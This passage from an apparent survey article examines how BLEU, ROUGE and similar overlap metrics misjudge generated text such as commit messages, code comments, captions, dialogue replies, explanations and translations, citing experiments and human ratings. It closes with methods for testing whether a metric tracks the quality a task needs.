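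Dong and colleagues also replaced up to 90% of the pattern messages in the training data with non-pattern messages. The models then wrote fewer pattern messages, and their overall BLEU score fell, entirely because they scored lower on commits where the programmer had used a pattern. The score hardly changed on other commits, which suggests that unusual messages are difficult to learn even with many more examples.

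### Plus and minus signs as the only input

Dong and colleagues ran an input ablation, an experiment that removes part of the input to see how much of the score depends on it. They replaced every word and symbol of code with the mark at the start of its line, so a change from "a = 0;" to "a = 1;" became four minuses followed by four pluses. They then retrained each model on the marks alone.

| Model | BLEU with code and marks | BLEU with marks only | Share of score kept |
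|---|---|---|---|
| NMT | 14.63 | 12.80 | 87% |
| PtrGN | 16.36 | 13.17 | 81% |
| CoDiSum | 16.57 | 14.24 | 86% |
| CoreGen | 13.53 | 10.28 | 76% |
| FIRA | 17.48 | 15.42 | 88% |

FIRA scored higher without any code than NMT and CoreGen did with it. Every model performed worse with only the code than with only the marks.

The marks are useful because they predict how a message begins. When a diff only added lines, 39% of programmers' messages fit the "Add" pattern, compared with 60% of messages from models given the code and 81% from models given only the marks. When a diff only deleted lines, the figures for the "Remove" pattern were 24%, 69% and 89%. The code made little difference to the score when the marks predicted the pattern correctly. On diffs that only added lines and for which the programmer had written an "Add" message, BLEU was 25.82 with the code and 23.25 without it.

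A model given only marks cannot identify which class, method or bug a change concerns, so any name it writes is a guess. Without any of this information, the models' BLEU scores fell by 12% to 24%, so the models could earn most of each score without the facts a colleague would read the message to learn.

It is less clear whether the problem was in the metric or the models. A BLEU score of 17.48 is low, and if a model makes little use of the code, removing the code should make its messages only slightly worse. A small drop in BLEU would then be accurate. Human ratings of the marks-only messages could have settled this, but Dong and colleagues did not collect any. Ratings close to those of the other messages would have shown that the problem was in the models, and much lower ratings that it was in BLEU.

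The marks also carry some information, since "Add" correctly describes a change that adds something. The experiment had no constant baseline, such as "Fix bug" for every commit, so it cannot show how much of the score needed no input at all. The input mattered more for messages in the programmers' own wording. Removing the code lowered BLEU by 16–32% for reference messages that fitted no pattern and by 10–20% for those that fitted one.

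### Comments on code

Programmers also write comments in their code, often a sentence above each function explaining what it does. In *Code to Comment "Translation"*, Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020) compared four collections of such comments with a standard dataset of German news sentences and their English translations. The comments combined words in far more repetitive ways, though they did not rely much more on a few common words. "Returns true if", "creates a new" and "factory method for" were all very frequent. Replacing the most common three-word runs with random words lowered BLEU more for the comments than for the translations, so a system can raise its score a lot by getting a few stock phrases right.

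Gros and colleagues then used an ordinary search engine with its default settings to find the most similar code in the training data, and copied its comment as the output. Each row of the table uses the version of BLEU usual for its dataset, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Copied comment | Best neural model listed |
|---|---|---|
| DocString, original version | 27.6 | 14.0 |
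| DeepCom, first version | 45.6 | 44.6 |
| DocString, shorter comments | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| FunCom, later version | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| DeepCom, larger version | 32.7 | 38.2 |
| CodeNN | 7.6 | 20.4 |
| German–English translation | 2.2 | 42.7 |

Copying did badly on CodeNN, which comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site whose members avoid posting duplicates. Its success on other datasets does not necessarily mean the metric is flawed, because a comment copied from one project may be correct for an almost identical function in another.

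The high scores in a second experiment are harder to excuse because it ignored the functions' code. Gros and colleagues randomly chose 5,000 pairs of functions, with both functions in each pair from the same class (a unit of code that groups related functions), and scored one function's comment against the other's. The average BLEU score was about 22, close to the best published results on some of the datasets. For pairs from different projects, it was about 3. They also scored 40 pairs of functions that do equivalent jobs in different software libraries, whose comments should mean much the same, and these averaged about 32. A comment on another function in the same class therefore scored about two-thirds as high as a comment on an equivalent function. This comparison is only approximate, because the comments in those 40 pairs were unusually short and none of the pairs in the experiment came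 from the published datasets.

Gros and colleagues also argue that the link between input and output is weaker for comments than for translation. For random pairs of examples, they correlated the similarity of the two inputs with the similarity of the two outputs. The correlation was 0.70 for translation and at most 0.15 for comments. This contrast depends on leaving out pairs whose inputs or outputs had nothing in common. With all 10,000 pairs included, the translation correlation is only 0.02, so the copying experiments are better evidence.

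### Different versions of BLEU

The 5,000 same-class pairs scored from 21.2 to 24.8, depending on which of seven BLEU programs was used. Gros and colleagues point out that this range is large compared with the improvements papers in the field were reporting. Shi and colleagues found similar discrepancies for descriptions of code.

Commit messages are even more sensitive to the choice of BLEU version because they are short. More than 17% of those in Tao and colleagues' dataset have fewer than five words. In one of their examples, the reference is "Fix merge conflicts" and the candidate is "fix merge conflicts". An unsmoothed version of BLEU gives the candidate 0, because a three-word text has no four-word sequences. A smoothed version that treats "Fix" and "fix" as different words gives it 25, and another that ignores capitalization and adds one to the counts gives it 100.

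The choice of BLEU variant can also change which system scores highest. On the dataset without duplicates, NNGen scored highest on unsmoothed BLEU, with 3.04 to CoDiSum's 1.74. On a variant that uses add-one smoothing and ignores case, CoDiSum scored highest, with 15.45 to NNGen's 9.07.

Tao and colleagues tested which version was most reliable by having three programmers rate 100 messages on which the versions disagreed strongly. The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.20 for unsmoothed BLEU, 0.54 for the smoothed version that distinguishes capitals and 0.62 for the one that ignores them. Dey, Vinayakarao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Commit Message Generation*, reanalysed the same 100 messages but found similar correlations for all three versions, between 0.68 and 0.71. Different software may explain the conflict. Dey and colleagues also found that ignoring capitals raised ROUGE-L's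 correlation from 0.73 to 0.80.

Both analyses concern how well a score reflects similarity to the reference, because the programmers rated similarity and not whether the message described the diff correctly. Smoothing also doesn't fix the problem of stock wording. In another of Tao and colleagues' examples, the reference is "Fix typo" and the candidate is "Fix typo in core-validation.adoc", which repeats the reference and adds a file name. In a third, the reference is "BAEL-3001" and the candidate is "BAEL-2412: Add a new class", which shares only a project prefix and a hyphen with the reference. All three versions of BLEU give these two candidates equal scores.

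### Language models and poor references

General-purpose language models, which can write commit messages without special training, have now replaced systems such as NNGen and FIRA. In recent comparisons, people clearly prefer the language models' messages, even though these have sometimes scored lower on BLEU than the older systems' messages.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compared COME, a specialised model from 2023, with several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave each language model 16 past commits similar to the new one as examples. Three volunteers then rated messages for 50 commits from 1 to 5, without knowing the source of each message.

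| Source of message | BLEU | Informativeness | Conciseness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COME | 25.07 | 3.15 | 4.37 | 4.09 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.04 | 4.08 | 4.59 | 4.71 |
| The programmers themselves | – | 3.55 | 3.98 | 4.31 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was level with NNGen on BLEU (NNGen scored 17.98), but the volunteers rated GPT-3.5-Turbo's messages higher than the references. A system that reproduced every reference exactly would therefore get a perfect BLEU score, yet the volunteers would rate its messages below GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

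Wu and colleagues also inspected 200 of the two best language models' messages that had scored zero on every overlap metric they used. They judged 58.5% of them correct. For one commit, the programmer had written only "Update urls.js", while GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote "Fix wrong URL for Adobe third party in Czech version". The two messages have no words in common, but a colleague could learn what happened only from the second. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same criticism of weak references and describes another system that lost to its baseline on BLEU and ROUGE-L but won in human evaluation.

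On commits made after January 2022, BLEU scores were consistent with the raters' judgments. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 32.99 to COME's 28.63, and the raters again found its messages more informative. Wu and colleagues attribute the earlier conflict between BLEU and the raters to poor references, which COME had learned to imitate. The raters found the newer references only slightly more informative, at 3.65, so better references are probably not the whole explanation. COME was trained on the older collection and may have been better at reproducing its wording.

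The conflict persists with a newer language model. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAMGen*, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 only the diff and compared it with older systems they had retrained on similar commits. Three people with programming experience rated the messages for 50 commits on a scale from 0 to 4. The table includes two of the older systems, CCT5 and CoRec.

| System | BLEU, Java | BLEU, C++ | BLEU, Python | Covers the main change | Explains the reason |
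|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT5 | 13.01 | 12.21 | 10.71 | 1.90 | 1.01 |
| CoRec | 9.57 | 7.63 | 8.73 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, diff only | 9.71 | 8.92 | 10.53 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

CCT5 has the highest BLEU score in all three programming languages, but the raters thought DeepSeek's messages were much better. On Java, CoRec has almost the same BLEU score as DeepSeek, although CoRec's messages hardly ever covered the main change. CCT5 is also ahead on ROUGE-L for Java and C++, but not for Python.

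Xiong and colleagues then gave DeepSeek additional information, including past messages for similar changes in the same project and related code from elsewhere in the project to show what the changed code was for. Their full system, CAMGen, uses both, along with a description of how the changed code connects to other parts of the program.

| Information given to DeepSeek-V3.2 | BLEU | Covers the main change |
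|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 9.92 | 2.65 |
| Diff and past messages | 12.30 | 2.96 |
| Diff and related code | 10.96 | 3.05 |
| Full system | 13.05 | 3.34 |
| Full system without past messages | 11.06 | 3.17 |
| Full system without related code | 12.86 | 3.01 |

Both additions improved BLEU and the rating, and the full system scored best on both, so BLEU was of some use. But it was misleading about which addition mattered more. Removing past messages from the full system lowered BLEU by 2.0 points and the rating by 0.17, while removing related code lowered BLEU by only 0.2 but the rating by 0.33. This is probably because past messages mainly show a model the project's usual wording, while related code helps it understand the change. A team that could afford only one of them would choose the wrong one if it relied on BLEU. The sample of 50 commits is small, and the use of related code is Xiong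 and colleagues' main contribution, but the difference between the two drops in rating was larger than chance would explain.

Another way to judge a generated message is by how much a programmer has to edit it before using it. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Commit Message Generation* (2024) compared automatic metrics with how much editing GPT-4's messages needed. According to Xiong and colleagues' summary, BLEU correlated only weakly with the amount of editing. The best predictor was edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, but it had an advantage because the researchers also used it to measure the editing.

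## Right content in other words: captions, dialogue, explanations, long answers and translation

GPT-3.5's commit messages were more informative than the programmers' own, but they scored lower on BLEU than those of an older system, partly because their wording differed from the references. This can happen in any task where one input allows many good texts. A photograph can have many accurate captions, and a remark can have many sensible replies, but a reference contains only one of them.

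### Captions

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives two pairs of human-written captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. In the scores below, one caption in each pair is the reference and the other is the candidate.

| Reference | Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" | "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" | 0.42 | 0.63 |
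| "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" | "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it" | 0 | 0 |

The girl and giraffe captions describe different photographs but share the phrase "standing on top of a", which accounts for every match longer than one word. The two kitchen captions describe the same photograph but have no words in common.

BLEU and ROUGE-L were poor at identifying the best captioning systems on COCO, even though it has at least five captions for each photograph and a good candidate will often share words with one of them. Anderson and colleagues compared the metrics with human judgements of 15 systems from a 2015 competition and of a set of human-written captions, using photographs with 40 captions each. A negative correlation in the table means that systems with higher metric scores tended to be judged worse on that quality.

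| What people judged | Correlation with BLEU | Correlation with ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Share of captions at least as good as a human-written one | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Correctness | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Amount of detail | −0.63 | −0.55 |

The systems with higher overlap scores tended to write more correct but less detailed captions. This fits the consensus captions, which scored well by leaving out risky details such as a car's colour. The near-zero correlations in the top row deserve some caution because one of the 16 data points is the human-written captions, which people rate highly but which score poorly on overlap. With so few points, one outlier can change a correlation a lot.

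Overlap metrics are much better at detecting gross errors than at choosing between captions from two systems. On another dataset, people chose which of two captions was closer to a reference. When one of the captions was wrong for the picture, ROUGE-L with five references agreed with their choice in 95.3% of cases. When both captions came from captioning systems, it agreed in only 60.3% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

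Anderson and colleagues' metric, SPICE, compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions. Later papers, such as *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), still present it as the solution to the older metrics' dependence on shared phrases. The 2026 paper adds, however, that SPICE, like the older metrics, does not measure fluency.

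### Conversations with many good replies

In dialogue, two good replies can have different meanings. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe et al., 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie. In the reference reply, the other person says no and proposes something active. In the candidate reply, they accept and mention a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the candidate's BLEU score is 0. Recognising synonyms would not help, because one reply accepts the suggestion and the other rejects it.

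Liu and colleagues tested the metrics on casual Twitter conversations and on technical help chats about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. They took 20 conversations from each dataset and collected five replies to each conversation: three from dialogue systems, one from a person, and one picked at random from elsewhere in the data. Volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the metrics' rank correlations with these ratings.

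| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, runs of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Half the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, no metric's correlation with the human ratings differs reliably from zero, and the same is true of ROUGE-L on Twitter. The sample is small, with 100 replies per dataset, but the volunteers agreed closely with each other, so noisy ratings cannot explain the weak results. A fifth of the replies were random lines, which gave the metrics some easy cases.

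The four-word BLEU score was practically zero for almost every reply. It still correlated with the Twitter ratings because smoothing let shorter matches slightly affect the score. Some of the agreement also came from punctuation and common function words. When Liu and colleagues removed these, the correlation for two-word BLEU fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Single-word BLEU was also much lower (0.10 against 0.17) when a reply's length differed from the reference's by more than about six words, but this hardly affected the volunteers' ratings.

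In one Twitter conversation, someone has just learned how many people a stadium can hold. In the reference reply, they thank the other person for the information and wish them a great evening. In the candidate reply, they say that this makes sense and add "thanks!" People rated the candidate highly even though the metrics gave it low scores.

Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to work better when the input largely determines what the text should say, as when a program turns a list of facts into a sentence, but they had not tested this. Good references also seem to help, as they did in Chang and colleagues' experiments with chatbot answers. But Oliva and colleagues still name dialogue as a task where overlap metrics are unreliable, citing the 2016 results.

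### When machine text outscores human text

One way to interpret a BLEU score is to compare it with the score of a human-written text on the same references. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) did this for explanations in *e-SNLI*. Each example in their dataset has two sentences, a label for whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and people's explanations of the label. In one example, one sentence says that an adult holds a stick, the other says that an adult is walking away empty-handed, and the explanation is that someone holding a stick is using their hands.

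Each pair in the test set has three human explanations. Camburu and colleagues used two as references and scored the third against them, along with explanations from three models. They also graded explanations by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones.

| Source of explanation | BLEU | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22.5 | about 90% |
| Model that chooses a label, then explains it | 22.4 | 34.7% |
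| Model that explains first | 24.1 | 49.8% |
| Model that explains first, with attention to individual words | 27.6 | 64.3% |

The best model scored five points higher than people on BLEU, although more than a third of its explanations were wrong. The weakest model almost equalled the human score, but only about a third of its explanations were correct in the cases where it had chosen the right label. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on human grading. BLEU did rank the three models correctly, but it did not accurately measure how close they were to human quality.

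A likely reason is that each person words an explanation in their own way, while a model trained on more than half a million explanations learns the most common wording. People also used stock phrases. Some wrote "Just because", copied the first sentence, added "doesn't mean" and copied the second. Camburu and colleagues counted such explanations as incorrect because they explain nothing. They searched the dataset for close matches to a list of these templates and had people rewrite the 11% of explanations that matched. If those explanations had stayed in the references, a model could have earned credit for using the same templates.

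Papers continued to use BLEU for explanations after their warning. *WT5?!* (2020) used it and credited Camburu and colleagues with proposing it, and *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (2021) did the same. *WT5?!* also applied BLEU to a second dataset, while advising readers not to trust the scores too much. In that dataset, the reference explanation for why one fills a printer with ink was "health complications", so a correct explanation would have scored zero. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which includes the e-SNLI work, calls the automatic evaluation of explanations an open question. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) reports both BLEU and the neural metric BLEURT, citing evidence that BLEURT agrees more closely with human ratings.

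Machine text also outscored human text in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021). Krishna, Roy and Iyyer built a system that searches Wikipedia and writes paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It came first on a public leaderboard that used ROUGE-L. They then scored some texts that did not answer the question.

| Answer | ROUGE-L (out of 100) |
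|---|---|
| RAG, a published system | 16.1 |
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, a published system | 18.5 |
| The question, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question scored higher than both published systems on these questions, and a random answer matched one of them. The repeated question contains the names and topics that a real answer is likely to mention, and a random answer has the forum's usual style and many common words. For a question about shielding electronics, an answer about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4, higher than the 18.6 for a human answer about metal containers.

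The new system scored higher than the longest human answer, but raters preferred the human answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%, with the rest tied. The score may understate the quality of the human answer, because Reddit users can read existing answers before writing their own and may avoid repeating them. The raters were mostly computer science students who knew little about many of the topics. But they told Krishna and colleagues that the two answers were often equally fluent and that one eventually went off topic, which people can notice without expert knowledge.

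The length of the system's answers helped its ROUGE-L scores. The answers averaged 187 words, while examples from an earlier model averaged 59, and shortening them lowered their scores. Two long texts on different subjects can share many ordinary words in the same order, which is all that ROUGE-L requires.

An input ablation was more favourable to ROUGE-L. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia passages that the system had found with random ones, the system's ROUGE-L score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. People also had just a slight preference, choosing the answers based on the real passages in 40% of cases and those based on random passages in 33%. The small change in ROUGE-L therefore correctly reflected how little the passages mattered. The system was ignoring them, perhaps because at least 81% of the test questions had a close paraphrase in its training data.

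Krishna and colleagues called for metrics that check meaning and factual accuracy. By 2025, researchers were training such metrics, including PrefBERT, specifically for long answers.

### Translation systems with their own phrasing

BLEU was designed for translation, where references usually leave less freedom than a conversation does. But a translation system can still score lower because it writes differently from its competitors. Callison-Burch and colleagues describe a 2005 evaluation of seven Arabic-to-English entries in which the entry people ranked first came sixth by BLEU score.

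Two translations of a sentence about Iran show how this could happen. The references say Kharazi would boycott a conference. The translation that people preferred says he "will not attend". The other loses this fact in a garbled sentence about his statements to the conference. The preferred translation matches 24 words and 12 four-word runs in the references, and the garbled one matches 27 words and 10 four-word runs. Two judges gave the preferred translation 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy, and the garbled one 3 and 2.

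English speakers had helped to produce the winning entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, so this was not a fair contest between machines. The other six entries came from statistical systems trained on the same texts. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy ratings among those six, but only 14% when the human-aided entry was included.

Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every system was automatic. They compared Systran, a commercial system based on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems they had trained on proceedings of the European Parliament. One was trained on all the data and the other on only 1/64 of it, an amount they chose so that its BLEU score would be slightly above Systran's. Three judges rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences for adequacy and fluency. The ratings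 showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran's quality.

The test sentences also came from the European Parliament. The statistical systems had learned its translators' usual phrasing, and the researchers had tuned at least the larger one to raise its BLEU score. Systran's rules came from elsewhere, so Systran was more likely to choose a correct phrase that the reference did not use.

This bias may have affected which ideas researchers pursued. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggest revisiting methods that had failed to raise BLEU scores, such as programs that work out which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. Choosing a better sense might change only one word in a sentence and so hardly affect the score.

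### Hand-written templates

Systems that turn data into text provide a more direct test, because some fill in templates and others learn their wording from examples. In an early study, *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009), Reiter and Belz compared BLEU, ROUGE and other metrics with human judgements of several programs that describe changes in the wind for weather forecasts. They concluded that the metrics might be useful for judging the quality of the language but not the content, although the evidence on language quality was weaker than they would have liked.

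Reiter and Belz point out that comparing a text with references measures how closely it resembles what writers produce, while readers care about how well it serves them. Writers do not always choose the best wording for readers, so a program that chooses better wording can score lower. Reiter and Belz also mention that BLEU's designers found that its scores agreed more closely with judges who knew only English than with bilingual judges, who could check a translation against its source.

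The E2E challenge later compared learned and hand-built systems on a much larger scale. Each system received a list of facts about a restaurant and had to write a recommendation. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, analysed the results of 20 main entries and their own baseline, a neural network called TGen.

One restaurant in the data, The Wrestlers, is cheap and has a customer rating of 1 out of 5. The reference reads "The Wrestlers offers competitive prices, but isn't rated highly by customers." A template system might write "The Wrestlers is cheap and has a customer rating of 1 out of 5." Every fact is right, but against this reference the sentence gets a BLEU score of 0 and a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.16. The sentence "The Wrestlers offers competitive prices and is rated highly by customers" gets the rating wrong but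 scores 0.59 on BLEU and 0.82 on ROUGE-1. The challenge collected several references for each input, which makes such extreme cases less likely.

The next table lists the two learned systems with the highest BLEU scores and all five systems based on rules or templates. METEOR is an overlap metric that also matches synonyms and different forms of a word. The last column counts the distinct three-word sequences in each system's output, excluding restaurant names.

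| System | Method | BLEU | BLEU rank (of 21) | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Different three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug | Neural network | 0.66 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.445 | 507 |
| TGen | Neural network | 0.66 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.448 | 597 |
| DANGNT | Hand-written rules | 0.60 | 13 | 0.66 | 0.435 | 301 |
| TUDA | Hand-written templates | 0.57 | 16 | 0.66 | 0.453 | 143 |
| FORGe3 | Templates taken from the training texts | 0.46 | 19 | 0.56 | 0.386 | 896 |
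| FORGe1 | Hand-written grammar | 0.42 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.369 | 549 |
| TR2 | Templates taken from the training texts | 0.42 | 21 | 0.55 | 0.397 | 4,687 |

None of the five systems based on rules or templates is in the top half by BLEU score, and three of them have the lowest scores. Neural systems do not always score higher, though. Two that wrote unusually short texts ranked 15th and 17th, probably because of BLEU's brevity penalty.

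Crowd workers ranked the outputs in two tests. For naturalness, they saw only the text and judged whether a native speaker could have written it. For overall quality, they also saw the facts it was supposed to express. The neural systems generally did well on naturalness and word overlap, but hand-built systems beat some of them on overall quality. Dušek and colleagues explain that basic neural models often failed to express the facts correctly, while a template has a place for each fact. As in the weather study, the overlap scores matched people's judgements of the language more closely than their judgements of the content.

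The challenge's overall winner, Slug, did have the highest BLEU score. Slug compared several possible outputs with the input and marked down those that left out facts.

TUDA ranked 16th on BLEU but first of 21 systems on METEOR. Its texts were the longest, averaging 31 words, compared with about 24 for the references. METEOR measures recall as well as precision and accepts synonyms, so a system that stated every fact in its own words probably did better on it than on BLEU. Some of the human-written references left out facts from the input, so stating those facts correctly could lower a system's BLEU score.

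TR2 had the lowest BLEU score, even though its templates came from sentences that people had written for the same dataset. It used almost as many different three-word sequences as a random set of the human texts, which had 5,166. Neural systems such as TGen and Slug used about a tenth as many. This variety did not help TR2's score, because an unusual phrase from one writer seldom matches what other writers chose. Errors in its templates may also have lowered the score. Dušek and colleagues noticed the same penalty for neural systems designed to produce more varied output.

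BLEU and ROUGE therefore reward the wording that the reference writers use most often, whether it comes from a template or a neural network. The fixed chest X-ray report scored well because its sentences were among the most common in the references. TUDA's sentences were at least as repetitive, but its designers had written them in their own words, and it scored lower than neural systems that had learned the crowd workers' usual phrases.

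### Where overlap scores are still useful

Callison-Burch and colleagues considered BLEU suitable for tracking broad, gradual changes to one system, comparing systems that work in similar ways, and tuning a system's settings until a better metric was available. They advised against using it to compare very different systems or to look for improvements that affect only a few test cases. A radiology model learning to recognise a rare disease would be one such improvement.

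*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) reached a similar conclusion about systems that learn to write from data. Automatic metrics reflected human judgements only weakly, and their performance varied with the dataset and the system. However, they were reliable at system level and could help developers find inputs that a system handled badly. Oliva and colleagues summarise the study as finding that overlap metrics were better at identifying poor systems than at separating mediocre ones from good ones. The caption experiments showed the same pattern, with 95% agreement when one caption was wrong for the picture and 60% for two machine-written captions. But metrics are not always reliable at system level, since BLEU had almost no correlation with overall quality across the captioning systems.

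In a 2025 review, Oliva and colleagues consider overlap metrics most useful when the output is short or has to match the reference closely. Being short is probably not enough, because commit messages are short and BLEU often fails on them. It matters more whether the input allows only a few acceptable wordings. Even then, BLEU may not be the best choice. The review cites a study of generated attack code in which BLEU and ROUGE with four-word runs failed to show whether the code was correct. The simpler metrics, exact match and edit distance, agreed best with human evaluation.

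Better references can make ROUGE more informative. In one study, researchers replaced the reference summaries of news articles with new ones by freelance writers, and ROUGE-L then agreed better with human ratings of faithfulness. LLM judges (large language models prompted to grade text) generally agree with people more than overlap metrics do, but Oliva and colleagues report that the correlations are still low to moderate and vary widely.

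Researchers in 2026 disagreed on whether to keep training systems on word overlap. Su and colleagues left BLEU out of the reward for their peer-review system because they thought it missed technical detail. Instead, they rewarded reviews that were similar in meaning to expert reviews, and checked the system's citations against the papers its searches had found. *DobicVLM*, the chest X-ray model, was trained with a reward that included ROUGE-L.

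## How to test whether a metric tracks the quality that matters

A team should write down the specific quality its task needs before choosing a metric. For chest scans, this might be the share of patients with a rare finding whose reports mention it, and the number of false alarms the team will accept. Sai and colleagues found that people's ratings of the same texts on different criteria often correlated only weakly. For image captions, correctness and thoroughness had a correlation of 0.41, so a metric that tracks one may track the other poorly.

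The order matters because dozens of metrics exist, and a team that has already seen the scores can pick whichever favours its own system. Celikyilmaz and colleagues advise choosing a metric that fits what the system's designers wanted it to do. The team also needs a trusted measurement of the quality, at least for a sample, such as an expert's count of the findings in 200 reports. Without one, the tests below can show that a metric rewards the wrong things but not that it rewards the right ones.

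### Floors

A floor is the score a text can get with little or no use of the input. The team computes three floors: one from a constant baseline, which uses the same text for every input, one from a random training text for each input, and one from the nearest neighbour, the training text whose input most resembles the new one. The constant text should score as high as possible, and one way to find it is to score each training text against the others and keep the one with the highest average. The team then reports every system's lead over the highest floor.

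The metric fails if a floor outranks a system that does better on the quality the team wrote down, as the fixed normal report did on ROUGE-L. It passes if the better systems score clearly above all the floors. The metric may still be sound when a floor scores high, because the systems may be no better than a fixed text. Corbière and colleagues suggest publishing the fixed template's result for every dataset, since it also indicates how difficult the dataset is.

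The nearest neighbour depends on how the team measures similarity. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tried several ways of choosing example reports for their language model to imitate. When they matched the scan to reports by general similarity, BLEU was 0.263 and clinical F1 was 0.446. When they also required the reports to have the same likely findings, BLEU fell to 0.208 and clinical F1 rose to 0.486. More than one kind of neighbour is worth trying, because matching by general similarity can favour wording over findings.

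Scoring higher than any fixed text is weak evidence that a system is accurate. The system may have learned to recognize which clinic an image comes from and imitate how that clinic's doctors write, which would raise its score even if it identified no additional findings.

### Shuffled references and altered inputs

To see how much of a score depends on the input, the team scores each candidate against its own reference and then against the references for other inputs. For *N* test cases with candidates *c<sub>i</sub>*, references *r<sub>i</sub>* and metric *m*, the difference is

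$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m(c_i, r_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} m(c_i, r_j)$$

A constant baseline has a gap of exactly zero, because both terms compare the same text with the same references. The heart sentences used earlier, where 70% of references report a normal heart, give these results for ROUGE-1:

| System | Own reference | Shuffled references | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "the heart is normal in size" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
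| Right 65% of the time in both groups | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Always right, in the reference's words | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Always right, in other words | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

When the systems are ranked by gap, the accurate system that uses other words ties with the one that uses the reference's words, and the constant baseline comes last. Even the perfect system could get 0.83 when scored against another patient's reference, so most of its score doesn't depend on the patient.

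The gap still depends partly on wording, since an accurate system that shared no words with any reference would also have a gap of zero. For BLEU, which pools its counts, the team can shuffle the whole list of references, recompute the score and average the scores from several shuffles.

The result also depends on which references the team shuffles. Comments on functions in the same class share far more wording than comments from different projects. If the team shuffles across projects, a model could show a large gap between its original and shuffled scores just by using the right project's vocabulary. Shuffling within a class would test whether the model had described the right function. A large gap shows that the output depends on the input, but not that it is accurate. For example, a system that repeats the user's question five times would have a large gap without answering the question.

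For an input ablation, the team replaces the system's input with a blank image, another patient's image or scrambled text. This is quick to do with a finished model, but the model may behave strangely on input unlike its training data. Retraining on the reduced input avoids that problem, as in the experiment that trained commit-message models on only the plus and minus signs.

People should also rate the ablated outputs. The metric fails if their ratings drop sharply while its score barely changes. It does not fail if both stay steady, as they did for the long answers written from random Wikipedia passages.

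Another check takes less work because it uses existing outputs. For each kind of finding, the team compares how often the system reports it when the reference does and when the reference does not. Corbière and colleagues did this for partial collapse of the lung. The model NV-Reason-CT reported it for 47% of the patients who had it according to the reference and 11% of the others. CT-CHAT reported it almost as often for patients without it as for patients with it, so its statements about the condition carried almost no information.

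### Controlled edits

This test uses two new versions of a correct text. One changes a single fact and keeps the rest of the wording, and the other keeps the facts and changes the wording. The metric then scores both against the original. A sound metric ranks the accurate rewording higher in nearly every pair. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) uses a similar count for pairs of correct and incorrect translations, and counts ties as failures. This rule matters for BLEU, which gave dangerous and harmless changes to the nodule sentence the same score.

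Random guessing would be right in half the pairs. BLEU and ROUGE could easily do worse, because a text with a one-word error keeps most of its matches with the reference, while a thorough rewording loses most of them. According to the instructions for the metrics task at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), one set of English-to-German references consisted of human translations that someone had paraphrased to avoid the original wording. With an ordinary human translation as the reference, BLEU ranked all 14 machine systems above these paraphrases. With the paraphrases as the reference, it ranked both ordinary human translations above every machine system. The paraphrases are an extreme case because they were meant to share as few words as possible with the originals, but the machine systems were the same in both rankings.

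Sai and colleagues measured the size of the error as well as the ranking. If *p* is the original text, *p̂* the edited one, *h* the score people give and *f* the metric's score, both from 0 to 1, the deviation is

$$s = \big(h(\hat p) - h(p)\big) - \big(f(\hat p) - f(p)\big)$$

Suppose people lower their score from 1 to 0.1 when "Cameron is the director of Titanic" becomes "Kate is the director of Titanic", but BLEU falls only from 1 to 0.76. The deviation is the drop in BLEU minus the drop in the human score, or 0.24 − 0.9 = −0.66. A negative deviation means the metric is too lenient. If a harmless synonym leaves the human score unchanged but lowers the metric's score by 0.3, the deviation is +0.3, which means the metric is too harsh.

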